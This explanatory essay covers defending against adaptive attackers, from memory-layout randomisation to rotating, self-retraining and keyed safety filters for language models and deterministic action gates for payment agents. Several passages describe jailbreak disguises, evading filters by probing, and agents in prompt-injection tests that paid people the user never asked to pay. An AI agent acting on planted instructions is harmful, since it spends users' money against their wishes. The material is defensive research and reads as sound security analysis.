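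*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) tested PaX, a version for Linux. Whenever a program started, PaX shifted three areas of its memory by separate random amounts: the program's own code, its libraries, and the stack, which keeps track of unfinished function calls. The arrangement within each area didn't change, so anyone who learned the address of one library function could work out the addresses of all the others.

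Without a leak, the attacker had to guess where the library area was, and on the 32-bit computers of the time it had only 65,536 possible positions. Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server that handled requests in copies of itself. A wrong guess crashed one copy, and the server started another with the same layout. When a guess was right, the connection hung for 16 seconds, which revealed the layout. Over ten trials, the attack took 29 to 810 seconds, averaging 216.

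A critic who signed as Brad objected on a security mailing list that this speed depended on the server allowing 150 simultaneous connections. Shacham and colleagues say that 150 was the default. Either way, the setting affects how fast an attacker can guess but not how many guesses the attack needs.

Suppose there are N equally likely layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The right layout is equally likely to be anywhere on the attacker's list, so the average number of tries is

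(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

If the computer draws a new layout after every guess, an attacker gains nothing by crossing off failed guesses. With N possible layouts, each guess has a 1/N chance of success, so the average number of guesses rises from about N/2 to N. For 65,536 layouts, that means 65,536 guesses instead of about 32,768. Drawing more than once between guesses makes no difference, so redrawing can at most double the work. At the speed of the experiment, redrawing would have added less than four minutes to the average attack.

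Limiting the rate of guesses can help far more. Shacham and colleagues describe a monitor that reacts to ten crashes in a minute. They point out that an attacker could avoid it by making nine guesses a minute. But at that rate the average attack would take two and a half days, about 1,000 times as long as in their experiment.

Having more possible layouts also helps. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least a trillion possible positions, which would take more than a century to search at the speed of their attack. A flaw that reveals the layout removes that protection. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* lists a way to bypass full randomisation on 64-bit Linux in under a second.

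Redrawing a learned filter may not even double the attacker's work, because the attacker needs only one of many misses. If a fraudster has a million versions of a forged invoice and the filter misses 1,000 of them, random guessing finds a miss after an average of 999 tries when the filter is fixed and 1,000 when the misses change after every try.

### When redrawing pays

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, conclude that the benefit depends on what the attacker has to learn. Redrawing the secret layout does nothing against an attack that never relied on it. It helps if the change comes after the attacker has learned something but before they use it. With memory layouts, that gap may be as short as two network round trips, because software can build the attack automatically.

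Redrawing helps most against attackers who build up knowledge in many steps. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte key that an attacker can guess one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding a fixed key never takes more than 1,024 probes. If the system changes the key after every 100 probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within 100 probes or start again. On their assumptions, the chance of success within 1,024 probes is then below 1%.

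An attacker who can send 250,000 probes still has about a 90% chance of success, and Evans and colleagues consider changing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective. Changing it after every four probes would raise the number needed for a 90% chance to about 40 billion. Such frequent changes may be practical, since they cite a system that changed keys of this kind every tenth of a second and slowed programs by an average of 14%.

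Poorly chosen settings can even make the protected system less secure than it would otherwise have been. *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses* reports this result for some of the settings that Anderson and Mitchell modelled at Sandia National Laboratories.

A fraudster who tries messages at random loses almost nothing when the firm replaces its filter. Someone who has spent weeks probing the boundary between passing and blocked messages loses some of that work, and someone who has bought a list of messages that pass might find that the new filter blocks all of them. The loss depends on how much the new filter differs from the old one.

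### Rotating among learned filters

Rotating among filters helps only if they fail on different inputs, and the same is true of choosing one at random. Filters trained on similar data often miss the same inputs, whereas a new memory layout is unrelated to the last one. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises an earlier scheme, which chose among three to six models, on the grounds that an attacker might find one input that fools them all.

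*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four defences that vary the models used to detect malware. Two chose among several models for each program they inspected, while the other two kept the same models for a time and then generated new ones. The attackers didn't know that the defence could change. In one test, the attackers collected the defence's verdicts on at most about 1,500 programs and used them to train four different models to imitate it. They then altered the features of malicious programs until at least three of the imitations classified them as harmless.

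In two collections of Android apps, up to 96% of the altered programs also got past the real defence. The highest rate for Windows programs was 42%, partly because the attackers could add features but not remove them. Against three of the four defences, an altered program that passed once then passed 100 times out of 100.

The fourth defence, StratDef, deliberately combined dissimilar models and was generally harder to evade. On one Android collection, fewer than 1% of the altered programs got past it, although attackers who kept querying the live defence succeeded much more often. A fixed rule that blocked a program if any of several models flagged it was also among the hardest defences to evade, but it raised many false alarms.

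Evans and colleagues describe a similar approach for ordinary software. The operator sends every input to two copies of a program with different memory layouts and treats any difference in their behaviour as a possible attack. If no address is valid in both layouts, an attack that needs a particular address can't work on both copies, so the operator doesn't need to keep the layouts secret.

The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) cites a more favourable result for rotation. A 2023 defence for language models reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to zero by choosing at random among several models. But if each attack was designed for a single model, one prompt might still fool them all.

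### Filters that retrain themselves

A firm can retrain its filter on attacks that got through, rather than rotate among existing filters. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this repeatedly, but they differ in what triggers an update.

At the Chinese security company Sangfor, staff decide when to update the filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they confirm that a new disguise or a new kind of harmful content is getting past it, and supply at least 30 examples. Software then writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrains a small model on a selection of these and the data kept from earlier updates. This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did most of the work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. For one of them, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the filter's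 F1 score rose from 22 to 99 out of 100.

Other systems update automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a filter after each prompt that looks unlike its training data. The filter needed a median of two adjustments to reach its best detection rate on a new type of attack. But harmful text can look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested this method, two of their six new threats never triggered an update.

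In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026), a language model checks a chatbot's answers for harm. When it finds a harmful answer, the system writes a rule describing how the request was disguised, such as by nested role-play, and applies the rule to later messages. In a test on one of Google's Gemini models, attacks almost never succeeded after the first batch of 20.

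*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) collects new attacks from the web and research papers, for example every week or month. When the input filter misses an attack but a second check catches the chatbot's response, the system also stores the prompt. The system started with no stored attacks, and its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It cannot learn this way from attacks that both checks miss.

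Automatic updates also let attackers influence the filter. Someone might send odd but harmless messages, hoping the filter will learn to block honest ones. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make this kind of poisoning harder.

Most of these results measure how quickly a filter learns attacks that already exist. Yang and colleagues used ten known types of attack and tested the filter on further prompts of the same types. Ming and colleagues used held-out customer traffic and three published attacks. Neither group studied the updated filter to look for new misses. Hu and Hooi did test an adaptive attack that combined disguises to avoid triggering the stored rules, and they report that their defence remained robust.

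*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter against an automated attacker. In each round, the attacker changes tactics until it finds misses in the current filter or runs out of attempts. The filter then trains on the results, along with harmless messages in the same disguises. The final filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. Fixed benchmarks can't measure how quickly the attacker could find new misses in this filter, which a firm would also want to know when deciding how long to keep it.

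### What each new version costs an auditor

An update can change verdicts that have nothing to do with its purpose. After an update to cover gambling, the score of Sangfor's filter on that threat rose from 60.0 to 98.6, but its score on OpenAIM, a general safety benchmark, fell from 77.8 to 73.8 before recovering to 77.0 in the next version.

In Sangfor's system, a version is ready if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The test compares each version only with the one before it, so a score could fall by 30 points over six updates without any version failing. No such decline happened, and the score on the first new threat stayed between 95 and 97. An auditor could guard against gradual decline by also comparing each version with a fixed baseline.

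An auditor's approval applies to the version tested, so it may lapse as soon as the firm updates the filter. The auditor could instead approve the procedure for making updates, as the FDA does for planned changes to medical devices. That approval would be no more reliable than the test each new version has to pass.

The firm also has to keep old versions of the filter so that auditors can replay past verdicts. A model the size of Sangfor's, with 1.7 billion parameters, takes up about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A year of daily versions would take up about 1.2 terabytes, which is cheap to store, but keeping software and hardware that can run every version is harder. If the filter changes after every unusual prompt, the firm needs to record each change and exactly when it took effect. Written rules take up little space and are easier to read, but they can conflict as they accumulate,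 and Hu and Hooi have no mechanism yet for resolving conflicts or removing old rules.

Memory randomisation has comparable drawbacks. Shacham and colleagues note that randomised programs are harder to debug and support. Rebuilding programs periodically with new layouts also interferes with security tools that detect tampering by checking whether files have changed.

### Can validation keep up with attackers?

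Suppose that an attacker starts searching when a new filter goes live, and that each replacement removes the old misses and makes the attacker start again. The table gives the time for which a discovered miss remains useful:

| Firm replaces the filter every | Attacker needs 2 minutes, using a copy | Attacker needs 10 days of live probing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Almost 30 days | 20 days |
| 14 days | Almost 14 days | 4 days |
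| 7 days | Almost 7 days | No time, because the search never finishes |

Replacing the filter every week stops a slow attacker but does little against one who gets a copy of every version. If the filter runs on customers' devices, every update gives attackers that copy. Replacement helps more if the filter runs only on the firm's servers, because a single stolen copy goes out of date.

Successive versions of a real filter miss some of the same inputs. If each update has a 90% chance of leaving a given miss in place, that miss lasts ten versions on average. Reducing the chance to 80% would halve that to five versions, the same benefit as updating twice as often. A firm may therefore gain more by making each version fail differently from the last than by releasing versions faster.

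Validation limits how often the firm can update safely. Running 3,000 test messages at ten a second takes five minutes, but reading the results takes longer. If the old and new filters disagree on 1% of last month's 100,000 messages, someone has to read 1,000 messages, which would take about 17 hours at one a minute. Testers also need time to look for ways around the new version, as an attacker would.

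Sangfor's 14 threats in two months average about one every four days. If each led to a separate release, an outside auditor who needed two weeks per version would be about three versions behind by the end of each audit. Ming and colleagues say that the pace of updates now depends on release review as well as on how often new threats appear.

A firm can respond to a known miss without replacing the whole filter. When it discovers a forged invoice that passes, it can write a rule to block that invoice and close copies of it, check the rule against last month's legitimate messages, and release it the same day. A fraudster could still get around the rule by rewording the invoice, but the rule would block the original while the firm tested a retrained filter.

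## Can a filter be unpredictable to attackers and checkable by auditors?

Replacing a filter often makes attackers' knowledge outdated, but it gives auditors another version to test and store. A firm could instead keep its filter and add a secret key, so that an auditor could recompute verdicts that attackers couldn't predict. The idea draws heavily on research into how citizens can check governments' random decisions.

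Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, described the problem in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2012 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. If a procedure is public and deterministic, and people know all its inputs, anyone can check a result by running the procedure again. This doesn't work if the procedure uses randomness or an input that officials have good reason to keep secret. When airport staff tell a passenger that a computer picked her at random for a search, she can't tell whether they singled her out. A way to verify the choice afterwards would let her check without knowing about the search in advance.

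### A checkpoint that passengers can check

Felten's follow-up CITP post describes a checkpoint that searches 5% of passengers. The checkpoint relies on a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency fixes a value, keeps it hidden, and can't change it before revealing it.

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it.
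2. Officials immediately roll dice in public to get another number, Q.
3. The agency adds the two to get the day's key, K = R + Q.
4. When a passenger gives the name N, staff compute S(K, N). S is a public function that says "yes" to a random-looking 5% of names, and a different key gives a different 5%.
5. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R. Passengers can then work out K, compute S(K, N) for their own names, and compare the answer with what staff told them.

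Keeping R secret stops passengers from working out in advance whether staff will search them. A commenter on Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* pointed out that if the agency always chose R = 1, everyone at the airport could do the calculation. The dice stop the agency from choosing a key that selects someone it dislikes. The agency has to commit to R before the dice are rolled, since otherwise it could pick an R that cancelled out the roll. Revealing R exposes staff who ignored the computer's answer, but only after the search.

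Felten doesn't say how many dice to roll, but one would be too few. A single die gives six possible keys for each R, and the chance that all six select a particular passenger is 0.05⁶, or about 1 in 64 million. The agency could use a computer to find such an R quickly, commit to it, and roll the die honestly, and the passenger would be selected whatever the roll. Ten dice, read in order, give about 60 million possible keys, and the agency could not find an R that would make noticeably more than 5% of them select the same person.

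The passenger's "name" must also be one the passenger can't change. Otherwise a smuggler could send someone through under one name, see that staff didn't search him, and use that name again. A commenter on the post suggested combining the name with something like a driving licence number. For people who pass through more than once, Felten suggested including the current time in the calculation, or always searching anyone who had already been through that day.

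Felten also considers a secret list of people whom staff always search. The agency could commit to the list and later prove that one passenger was on it without revealing anyone else. A reader objected that people could find out whether they were on the list by travelling a few times, and Felten agreed. Someone who isn't on the list has only a 1 in 400 chance of being searched on both of two days. Searching listed people less often would hide the list better, but staff would then let some of them through unsearched.

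### The visa lottery that didn't randomise

The law article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Felten and colleagues, 2016) applies these tools to government decisions more broadly. It argues that officials should be able to prove that they applied the same rule to everyone and set it before they knew whom it would affect. Its main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants.

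The lottery for 2012 failed to pick winners at random. Almost 15 million people applied over 30 days, but 98% of the winning applications came from the first two days, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). A new program was supposed to shuffle the applications but took them in the order the computer had stored them. About 22,000 winners had seen their results before the State Department cancelled the draw and held another. Most of those who sued did not win the second draw.

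The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that officials had stopped using a commercial program that had worked for years. The contractor that wrote the replacement tested whether it selected the right total number of people and applied the right limit to each region. Those tests couldn't reveal that the order wasn't random.

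In the redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose, the State Department would publish a commitment to its source code long before the draw, and another to the applications. The program would compute all its random numbers from one short random value, called a seed, so anyone with the seed, the code and the applications could repeat the draw. The Department couldn't be allowed to choose the seed alone, since it could try millions of seeds until its favourites won. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of a US lottery association who planted software on the machine that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. They suggest making the seed by combining random values from several sources, such as a public ceremony, outside organisations and the applicants.

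Publishing the applications would expose the applicants, and people at home already suspect some winners of having worked secretly for the United States. The Department could instead publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

These measures might not have prevented the 2012 failure. The faulty program was deterministic, so rerunning it on the same stored files would have produced the same winners, and a zero-knowledge proof would have shown that the Department ran the program it had committed to. Someone would still have needed to read the code or notice the dates on the winning applications, as the people who complained did. Kroll and colleagues say that following a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule. They also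 note that an operator could add fake applicants, or refuse to open a commitment, in which case a court might assume the worst about its contents.

The lottery now has more basic problems. Rahman (2026) reported in *Green card update* in November that the government had not opened registration for the 2027 draw, and that an appeals court had suspended an order requiring it to do so.

### Giving a safety filter a key

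Suppose the payment firm has a randomised filter that blocks message x with probability h(x). Instead of making a fresh draw each time, the firm can compute the draw from the message itself, using a keyed pseudorandom function F and a secret key k. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the output decides the verdict:

block x if F_k(x) < h(x).

The function is deterministic, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. *OnePath* (2024), a paper on private computing in the cloud, gives the standard definition. Let D be any efficient program that submits inputs, sees the outputs, chooses further inputs in response, and finally answers 1 or 0. F is pseudorandom if, for every such D, the difference

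| Pr[D answers 1 when given F_k] − Pr[D answers 1 when given a truly random function] |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer.

An auditor who holds the key and the filter can now replay every verdict without a log of random draws. An attacker who has the filter but not the key can compute the odds for any message but can't find out privately which messages will pass. Resending a blocked message is also pointless, because the draw will be the same. If every harmful message has a 0.1% chance of getting its own lucky draw, the three kinds of filter compare like this:

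| | Fixed filter | Fresh draw each time | Keyed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a stolen copy shows, without the key | Exact verdicts | Odds only | Odds only |
| Resending a blocked message 1,000 times | Never works | Works 63% of the time | Never works |
| Reusing a message that got through once | Always works | Works 0.1% of the time | Works until the key changes |
| What an auditor needs to replay a verdict | Input and state | Input, state and logged draw | Input, state and key |

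A message that gets past a keyed filter can be reused against every copy with the same key. A vendor that rents its filter to a hundred firms can limit the damage by giving each firm its own key. A message that gets through at one firm may then be blocked at the next.

Researchers have built keyed classifiers, mostly to protect image recognition. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), a secret key determines how the software transforms an image before classifying it. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) extends the approach and assumes an attacker who knows the design and the training data but not the key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that looks for unusual values inside a neural network. The key determines which check the detector uses, and the defender changes the key in response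 to attacks.

These are research designs, and it isn't clear whether any company uses a keyed AI safety filter. An outsider couldn't tell by testing a filter, because a keyed one would give the same verdict on the same message every time, as an ordinary fixed filter does.

### How an attacker would respond

An attacker's obvious response is to reword the message. Changing a single character makes a pseudorandom function produce an output that looks unrelated to the old one. A thousand rewordings therefore have the same 63% chance of success as a thousand copies sent to a filter that draws at random each time. A key helps even less for a firm that tosses a coin to choose between two checkers, each of which misses a different disguise. If the firm uses a key instead of the coin, a fraudster who sends five versions of one disguised invoice has a 97% chance of getting at least one through.

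The firm could ignore spaces and capital letters when it computes the draw, but it can't anticipate every synonym. It would do better to base the draw on something that is hard to change, just as the checkpoint needs a "name" that passengers can't alter. If the draw depended on the month and the bank account due to receive the money, all thousand rewordings would share one draw. But a fraudster whose account got a lucky draw could keep using that account for the rest of the month.

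An attacker can also learn from live probing by sending many slight variations of a message and counting how many pass, which gives an estimate of h(x) for messages of that kind. The key doesn't prevent this, because it hides only the outcome for each message and doesn't change the probability of passing.

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) describes a system that trains many yes-or-no classifiers, each on a different random division of the image categories into two groups. These random divisions act as a secret key. Each category has its own pattern of yes and no answers. If an image's answers come close enough to one pattern, the system assigns the image to that category, and otherwise it declines to answer.

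Shi and colleagues proved a security guarantee, given an assumption about how hard the individual classifiers are to fool. But the proof assumes the attacker sends only one batch of queries, chosen in advance. In experiments, the system also held up against ten rounds of queries from a standard attack that trains an imitation of it. They say their analysis doesn't cover attackers who make tens of thousands of queries and adapt each one to the last answer, as the boundary searches on live filters do.

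Their method is also hard to apply to safety filters. The secrecy comes from how the system groups the categories other than the two the attacker wants to confuse. A filter that only allows or blocks has no other categories, so there would be nothing to keep secret.

An attacker with a copy of the filter can also look for messages that pass under every key, which are those where h(x) is zero. Such messages may exist when the filter picks among similar models. An auditor should search for them too, and can do so without the key.

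The worst case is a stolen key, which lets a thief find rewordings with lucky draws without having a copy of the filter. If the filter would block a forged invoice with probability 0.999, the thief needs a rewording whose draw is at least 0.999. Finding one takes about 1,000 private calculations on average, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

### What cryptographers have proved about simpler filters

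Researchers know precisely when a key helps one much simpler kind of filter, the Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a compressed list that always returns "yes" for an item on the list and occasionally returns "yes" for one that isn't. To store a million email addresses with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 10 bits per address, or 1.25 megabytes in total, however long the addresses are.

In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, Naor and Yogev describe a mail system that stores its approved senders in a Bloom filter. The filter can miss spam by wrongly accepting an address that was never approved. Such misses are rare under the usual analysis, which assumes that senders choose their addresses without seeing the filter's answers. But a spammer can test addresses by sending mail to his own account, collect the ones that pass, and use them to send spam to other users.

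Naor and Yogev define security as a game. The attacker knows the list and tests items against the filter, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. At the end, the attacker must name a new item that isn't on the list but gets a "yes". The filter is secure if the attacker's chance of success stays at about the normal error rate for any feasible number of tests.

They proved that Bloom filters can be both secure in this sense and usefully smaller than an exact list if and only if one-way functions exist. Modern cryptography depends on these functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

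One direction of the proof gives a construction. Before looking up an item, the system scrambles it with a keyed pseudorandom permutation, a function that shuffles all possible inputs without mapping any two to the same output. The attacker can still choose the queries, but without the key they amount to random ones. This works with any Bloom filter, and the only extra memory it needs is for the key.

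The proof in the other direction describes an attack. If one-way functions didn't exist, an attacker could ask the filter about random items, efficiently work out memory contents that would explain its answers, and build an imitation from them. With enough questions, the imitation would agree with the real filter on almost every item, so the attacker could use it to find misses in private. Naor and Yogev show that a version of this attack works even if the filter randomises its answers or changes its memory after every question, so fresh randomness can't replace cryptography in a Bloom filter.

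Even without cryptography, a filter can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power as long as the number of queries is limited. The memory it needs grows in proportion to that limit. A firm that restricts how often people can query its filter therefore gets some security from the restriction alone.

The payment firm can't protect its learned filter by scrambling the inputs, as it could with a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter's mistakes don't depend on what an email address means, so scrambling the addresses harmlessly changes which ones it gets wrong. A learned filter needs the meaning of the invoice text, and scrambling that text would destroy the evidence of fraud. But if the text stays readable, an attacker can exploit whatever the model has failed to learn. A key can make the draw unpredictable, but it can't hide those gaps in the same way.

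The firm needs neither a Bloom filter nor a key for its list of approved payees. An exact list of a few thousand names takes up very little memory and never matches a name that isn't on it.

### Hash tables and running totals

Keyed hashing applies the same idea to everyday software. A hash table stores each item in a slot that the program calculates from the item itself, so it can find the item quickly later. If many items land in the same slot, the program must search them one by one. Adding 100,000 items to one slot takes about 5 billion comparisons, so an attacker who knows the calculation can bring down a website with one carefully designed request. Python and Rust therefore mix a random secret key into the calculation by default.

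The key works well here partly because it affects only the program's speed. Every item is in the table whichever slot it lands in, so the key doesn't change anyone's answer. But the secret can leak. Naor and Yogev describe earlier work by Lipton and Naughton showing that an attacker might identify the calculation by timing how long each new item takes to store.

Research on streaming algorithms shows how a program's answers can reveal a secret. These algorithms summarise more data than they can store, usually with the help of random choices. Suppose the firm estimates how many messages it receives by secretly tracking 1% of senders and multiplying their message count by 100. The estimate rises by 100 when a tracked sender writes and stays the same when anyone else does. An attacker who can see the running estimate can therefore find some untracked senders and send everything through them.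 Using cryptography to choose the 1% wouldn't help, however strong it was, because the attacker doesn't need the key.

The same weakness affects linear sketches, more sophisticated methods that compress a long list of numbers into a few weighted sums. Naor and Yogev cite a result by Hardt and Woodruff that no linear sketch can keep giving good estimates of the list's Euclidean length, a measure of its overall size, to someone who chooses enough inputs in response to earlier estimates.

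This doesn't contradict the result on Bloom filters, because the attacker in that game has to find a new miss, whereas a real spammer can benefit from repeating an old one.

Studying a deterministic program doesn't help an attacker evade it if the program is correct on every input. For example, an attacker will never find an input that an exact message counter counts wrongly. This is the best case for determinism, and a firm can achieve it for counting messages or enforcing a $500 limit, but not for recognising fraud.

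### Who should hold the key?

The firm could misuse the key. An employee who wants a friend's forged invoice to pass could try different keys until one lets it through. If the filter would block the invoice with probability 0.999, about 1,000 tries will usually be enough. An auditor who later replayed the verdict would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the firm should commit to its part of the key before any invoices arrive and combine it with public dice rolls, as at Felten's checkpoint.

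The auditor needs access to the key, and each additional person who holds it could lose or sell it. The firm could instead keep the key in a secure device that computes draws without releasing it. The auditor would then send in messages and check the results, but would have to trust the device.

Revealing the key afterwards lets everyone check the draws, as it does at the airport, but the firm then needs a new key for the next period. Changing keys is easy, and a year of daily 32-byte keys takes up about 12 kilobytes, compared with more than a terabyte for daily versions of even a small model. However, after a key change, an honest invoice that passed on Monday might not pass on Tuesday, and the firm would have to explain that to its supplier.

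A verifiable random function would let the firm keep its key secret. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* proposes using one to choose whom the US tax authority audits. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the output, but each output comes with a proof that anyone can check using a matching public key. Roughly, the proof is a digital signature on the input, and the output is a hash of that signature. The firm could give a supplier the proof for its own invoice without revealing anything about anyone else's draw. The supplier would still have to trust the firm about h(x), unless the firm also supplied a zero-knowledge proof about the model. Kroll and colleagues warn that such methods can be inefficient for some uses.

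In the taxpayer scheme, someone who is audited can check that the selection was fair, but nobody complains about escaping an audit. Officials could therefore leave a friend off the list, or select the friend and then do nothing. Filters have the same problem. Honest suppliers will contest blocked invoices, but no fraudster will report one that the firm wrongly let through, so only an auditor who sees all the records can find those invoices.

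If the firm uses randomness only to choose which payments a person reviews, it may not need a lasting secret. It could hold the day's payments until evening, commit to the complete list, and then roll dice in public to select one in twenty. Nobody, including the firm's own staff, could know the selection in advance, and there would be no key to steal. This method wouldn't work for a filter that has to respond within a second, because it couldn't wait for the evening selection.

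## What can a fixed rule guarantee about an AI agent's actions?

The payment firm's $500 limit doesn't need a secret key, because studying the rule doesn't help a fraudster exceed it. How much the limit protects the firm depends on whether every payment goes through the gate and how much harm a fraudster can do with payments of $500 or less.

### How an action gate works

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to pay an invoice. An action gate is part of that software. In the version that Bhattarai and Vu call a Command Gate, each action takes three steps:

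1. The model proposes an action by choosing a type from a fixed list and filling in the details, such as pay(payee, amount).
2. Code outside the model checks the proposal against the policy and the current state, such as today's list of approved payees, and returns "allow" or "deny".
3. If the answer is "allow", a separate program carries out the action. The model never sends commands to the bank itself.

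The filter checks the proposed payment but not the email that prompted it, so a persuasive email can't change the result. If the filter denies the payment, the agent usually gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem about a system with a list of action types and a function that allows or denies each action based on its type, details and context. If code computes this function correctly without a language model, and every action has to pass it, then no sequence of model outputs can run an action whose type is not on the list or that the function denies.

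To prove the theorem, suppose a denied action ran. Every action has to pass the check, so the check must have returned "allow". But σ returns "deny" for that action and the code computes σ correctly, which is a contradiction. The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, and it holds whether or not the policy is right, even if the policy allows every payment and so provides no protection. It is still useful to the firm because it shows that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model and lists what the firm has to get right instead.

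### When the guarantee holds

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson required that this kind of check run every time, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three conditions to gates for AI agents.

The check doesn't run every time if the agent has another route to the bank. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can check only the actions that pass through it, while an agent may also be able to start programs or open network connections. If the payment agent can run scripts and read a file containing the bank password, it can pay anyone without passing through the gate. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) closes such routes by giving the credentials for making changes only to the software behind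 the gate.

The agent must also be unable to change the gate or its data. If it can edit the list of approved payees, a fraudster can email it instructions to add a name and then pay an invoice. Changes to the list need their own rule, such as requiring a person's approval.

The state the gate reads must also be true. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims. Even so, its matching code made a mistake in two tests. The gate was meant to allow deletions only of files the user had named, and an attacker's planted text told the agent to delete files 1 and 2. The user's request happened to contain a numbered list, and the gate accepted the list numbers as file names.

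Finally, the firm has to decide what happens when the gate crashes. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the action through, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* blocks the action. For the payment firm, blocking is much safer, because otherwise an attacker could get past the gate with an invoice that crashes it.

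### Why searching the gate's code doesn't pay

An attacker with a copy of a learned filter can use it to search for harmful messages that get through, because the filter only approximates the line between harmful and harmless messages. The payment gate checks exactly whether an amount is above $500, so no search will find a larger payment that it allows.

A fixed rule can apply its condition exactly and still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to stop. Suppose a firm tries to stop fraud with a list of banned phrases. A message either contains one of the phrases or doesn't, but a fraudster can commit fraud in other words. A $500 limit on each payment is more useful because the firm can't lose more than $500 on any one payment.

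The code also has to test the condition correctly. A gate that compared numbers but ignored currencies would allow a payment of 500 pounds, which is worth more than $500. An attacker with a copy of the code could find this mistake, but so could an auditor, and a single correction would remove it.

### Harm within the rules

A fraudster who can't break the rules can still look for harm the rules allow. If the firm's only rules are the $500 limit and the approved list, a fraudster who controls an approved payee can collect $5,000 in ten payments of $500, each of which the gate correctly allows.

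Yu and colleagues saw something similar in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. In the banking tasks, their gate allowed transfers only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. Each test paired an ordinary task with an attack. The attack succeeded in 134 of 288 tests without the gate and in none with it. But in 8 of the tests with the gate, the agent responded to the planted instructions by paying someone the user had paid before. With a different model, the agent did this in 11 of 140 tests and sent $41,250 in total, including four payments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The attacker didn't receive this money, but an attacker who was already one of the user's payees could have.

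The payment firm can reduce this risk with a running total. Let T be the amount already paid to a payee today. The gate could allow a payment of amount a only if

a ≤ $500 and T + a ≤ $2,000.

The first four of the fraudster's ten payments now pass and the other six fail. The gate also has to update the total as it approves each payment. Otherwise, if the total were $1,600 and two $400 payments arrived together, each would fit within the remaining $400 and the payee would get $2,400.

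The running total limits how fast the fraudster can steal, but not how much they can steal in the end. The fraudster can take $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, or $14,000 over a week. Someone who controls three approved payees can take three times as much unless the firm also caps its total payments. That total cap would limit the firm's loss to the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices. But a fraudster could then use up the cap early in the day and leave honest suppliers unpaid. Even without fraud, a supplier with $2,600 of genuine bills would have to wait until the next day for some of the money.

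### Gates at a simulated airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so a cancellation that the policy forbids goes through without an error. In 78% of the failures of an agent based on GPT-4o mini, the airline's database ended up wrong and no tool reported a problem.

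With four hand-written gates, the agent's success rate on 50 tasks, each run five times, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated and the true gain could be close to zero. Blocking forbidden changes helped the agents succeed because those changes would have spoiled the final result.

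An audit compared the actions the gates blocked with the correct solution to each task. The gate for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while a gate for baggage changes was right only 2 times out of 42, even though both were deterministic. The researchers credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain. When they removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, and removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Differences this small could be chance, so the audit is better evidence for the cancellation gate than the removal test is.

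The gate should check records rather than rely on the conversation. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts because the gate checked the booking itself, while agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16. A gate can't supply the right action, however, and in another task the agent kept failing even though the gate kept blocking its wrong actions.

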